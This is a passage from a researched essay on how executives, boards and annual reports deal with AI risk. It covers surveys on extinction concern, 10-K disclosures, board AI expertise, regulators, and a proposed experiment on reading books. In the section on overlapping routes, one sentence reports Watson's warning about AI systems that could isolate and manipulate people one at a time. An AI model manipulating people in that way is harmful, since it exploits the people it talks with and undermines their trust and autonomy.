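The consulting firm BCG (2026) found that 41% of executives were concerned about a "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions". This could refer to the control problem, but BCG lists it between privacy and regulatory compliance, and it could also describe a bank that can't explain why its software refused a loan. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) found that "safety and security" was the top concern among corporate leaders, investors and the public, but that phrase could cover anything from a data leak to a pandemic.

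| Survey | Who answered | Result | Asked about extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, June 2023 (Egan) | 119 chief executives | 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five or ten years | Yes |
| Gartner, after May 2023 | 114 chief information officers | 72% had slight or moderate concern about an existential threat | Yes |
| Harris Poll, 2025 (Fortune) | 500 chief executives | 74% could lose their jobs without gains from AI | No |
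| Conference Board, February 2026 (Axios) | 142 chief executives | 60% named AI or new technology as a top concern | No |
| Just Capital, April 2026 | 105 corporate leaders | 90% expected AI to be a net benefit to society within five years | No |

The two surveys that covered extinction used different questions and sampled different kinds of executive, so they can't show whether concern rose or fell. Nor can the 90% in Just Capital's survey who expected a net benefit, because someone who saw a 5% chance of disaster could still expect one. Between the spring and summer editions, the share of corporate leaders who expected large-scale job losses within two or three years rose from 13% to 22%. That expectation is closer to Kai-Fu Lee's forecast than to Bostrom's.

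### AI risk in annual reports

Evidence about conduct is easier to check, because American public companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual report called a 10-K, and they can be sued or fined if it is misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies for words such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

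Larger companies mention AI risk more often. The Conference Board found that 72% of S&P 500 companies listed AI among their risks by August 2025, up from 12% in 2023. By December the figure was 83%, according to *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). A separate Conference Board study (2026) showed that large European companies also began to report AI risks more often after 2023.

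The reports contain much less about catastrophe. In the Conference Board's August figures, 38% of companies described risks to their reputation and 20% described cybersecurity risks. The other categories were law and regulation, intellectual property, privacy, and trouble adopting the technology. There was no category for catastrophe, though a cyberattack could contribute to one.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues looked more closely at 50 companies: ten of the largest technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers sorted 444 sentences by hand. Legal risks came up most, followed by competitive ones such as falling behind in AI. For harms to society, they used an existing classification that includes dangerous AI capabilities, but they found no disclosures of that kind.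 They also found none about job losses caused by AI or what might happen when several AI systems interact.

Fifty companies is a small sample. If 2% of all companies had disclosed dangerous capabilities, a random sample of 50 would include none of them more than a third of the time. The ten technology companies are more informative because they weren't chosen at random and included Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. DeepMind's chief executive had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but the researchers found no disclosure about dangerous capabilities in Alphabet's report for 2024. The big technology companies did write about misuse, usually as something other people might do with their products.

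The law partly explains the gap. A 10-K covers risks to the company and its securities, and the ethics guides limited ethical risk in nearly the same way. Human extinction would harm the company too, but a lawyer drafting the filing has no reason to mention it and may worry that an admission about dangerous products would be used in court. The omission of catastrophic risk from a 10-K is therefore weak evidence about what executives believe, but better evidence that companies have not made this risk part of how they formally manage AI.

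Many disclosures also warn only in general terms that AI might fail or that rules might change, without describing any precaution. A company can add such a warning to its annual report without changing anything else it does.

### What directors hear

Boards have started to treat AI as their responsibility, but few directors know much about it. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed expertise in AI rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with expertise in technology generally rose from 20% to 51%. In its survey of 130 executives, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI. Cybersecurity and data breaches were named by 58% as among the most significant AI risks to their company, and privacy by 33%.

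Advice to boards concentrates on who is responsible for AI. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) summarised reports from ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors on how to vote at company meetings. In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of American investors wanted companies to disclose clearly what role the board plays in overseeing AI, and nearly half wanted that role written into committee charters or similar documents. Morrison's *AI Governance* (2026) summarised a Conference Board study in which many companies had formal AI principles but applied them unevenly. The wider problems she lists are the workforce, the environment and regulation.

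A board could use these oversight arrangements for catastrophic risk, because a committee with a written duty to oversee AI has the authority to ask suppliers about dangerous capabilities. But a charter only establishes who should ask, and directors who have heard mostly about data breaches will probably focus their questions on those.

TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, an article for people who run company technology, discusses existential risk directly but steers readers away from it. Several of the experts it quotes think that talk of doom distracts from bias, privacy and security. One of them, Davi Ottenheimer, says that when a supplier promises safety, a buyer should ask where the controls are enforced, which would help with either kind of risk. The article also recommends ranking risks by probability and severity, and asking a list of questions, including how the effects of a failure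 would scale. Answering that last question honestly might lead a company to consider catastrophic risk more than the article intends.

### News, laboratories, consultants and regulators

Books were one of several ways warnings about AI could reach a company, and the others were often faster. News outlets spread the extinction statement within hours and then reported on the Yale poll.

Leaders of AI laboratories spoke to executives directly. Harvard Business Review serialised *AI-First*, a book by Adam Brotman, a former chief digital officer of Starbucks, and the technologist Andy Sack. They interviewed Sam Altman, Suleyman, Hoffman and Gates, who argued that people were underestimating AI. In Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*, the host says Gates believes that superintelligence is coming, that nobody has a clear way to slow it down, and that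 this is largely a good thing. A manager could take that as a warning or as a reason to buy AI sooner, and the title *AI-First* suggests the second reading.

Consultants and research firms mostly warned about competition. Gartner told companies that "corporate survival will be at stake" unless senior executives learned more about AI.

Regulators had the most direct influence on what companies disclosed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the 10-K, repeatedly warned companies not to exaggerate their use of AI and to describe its risks specifically, and it fined some that misled investors. Earlier research on cybersecurity, reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, found that companies reported more risks after the commission issued guidance. ChatGPT's release is another obvious cause of the increase in AI disclosures after 2022. Together, regulation and ChatGPT's release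 explain the increase without any influence from books.

Privacy, discrimination and damage to reputation appear in companies' annual reports and are also the main subjects of the ethics guides. This overlap could mean that the guides influenced companies, or that company lawyers simply read the new laws. If *The Coming Wave* had changed how companies assess risk, engineered pandemics or dangerous models should appear somewhere in their disclosures, but researchers who looked for mentions of dangerous capabilities found none.

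Laws aimed at AI developers go further. TechTarget quotes Andrew Pery, an AI ethics specialist, on new laws in California and New York that require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties don't apply to an insurer that buys a model, but the insurer can read the developer's disclosures before signing a contract. The text of a law doesn't show what its drafters read, so finding out whether a book led to such a law would require asking the legislators and their staff.

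The routes also overlap, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Suleyman reached executives as an author, as an interviewee in *AI-First* and as the head of Microsoft's AI division. Watson, who wrote *Taming the Machine*, also appears in the TechTarget article, where she warns about AI systems that could isolate and manipulate people one at a time. An executive who agrees with either of them may not have read their books.

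An experiment could separate the effect of reading a book from other influences. A business school could give a randomly chosen half of an executive class *The Coming Wave* and the other half a book on another subject, then ask everyone the same questions about AI before the course and six months later. The school could also check whether the executives' companies had changed their supplier contracts or limited what their AI agents may do without approval. Hoes and Gilardi measured a shift in concern about extinction after people read only five headlines, so a book might well have an effect. It would be harder to find out whether that effect lasted until the next budget.
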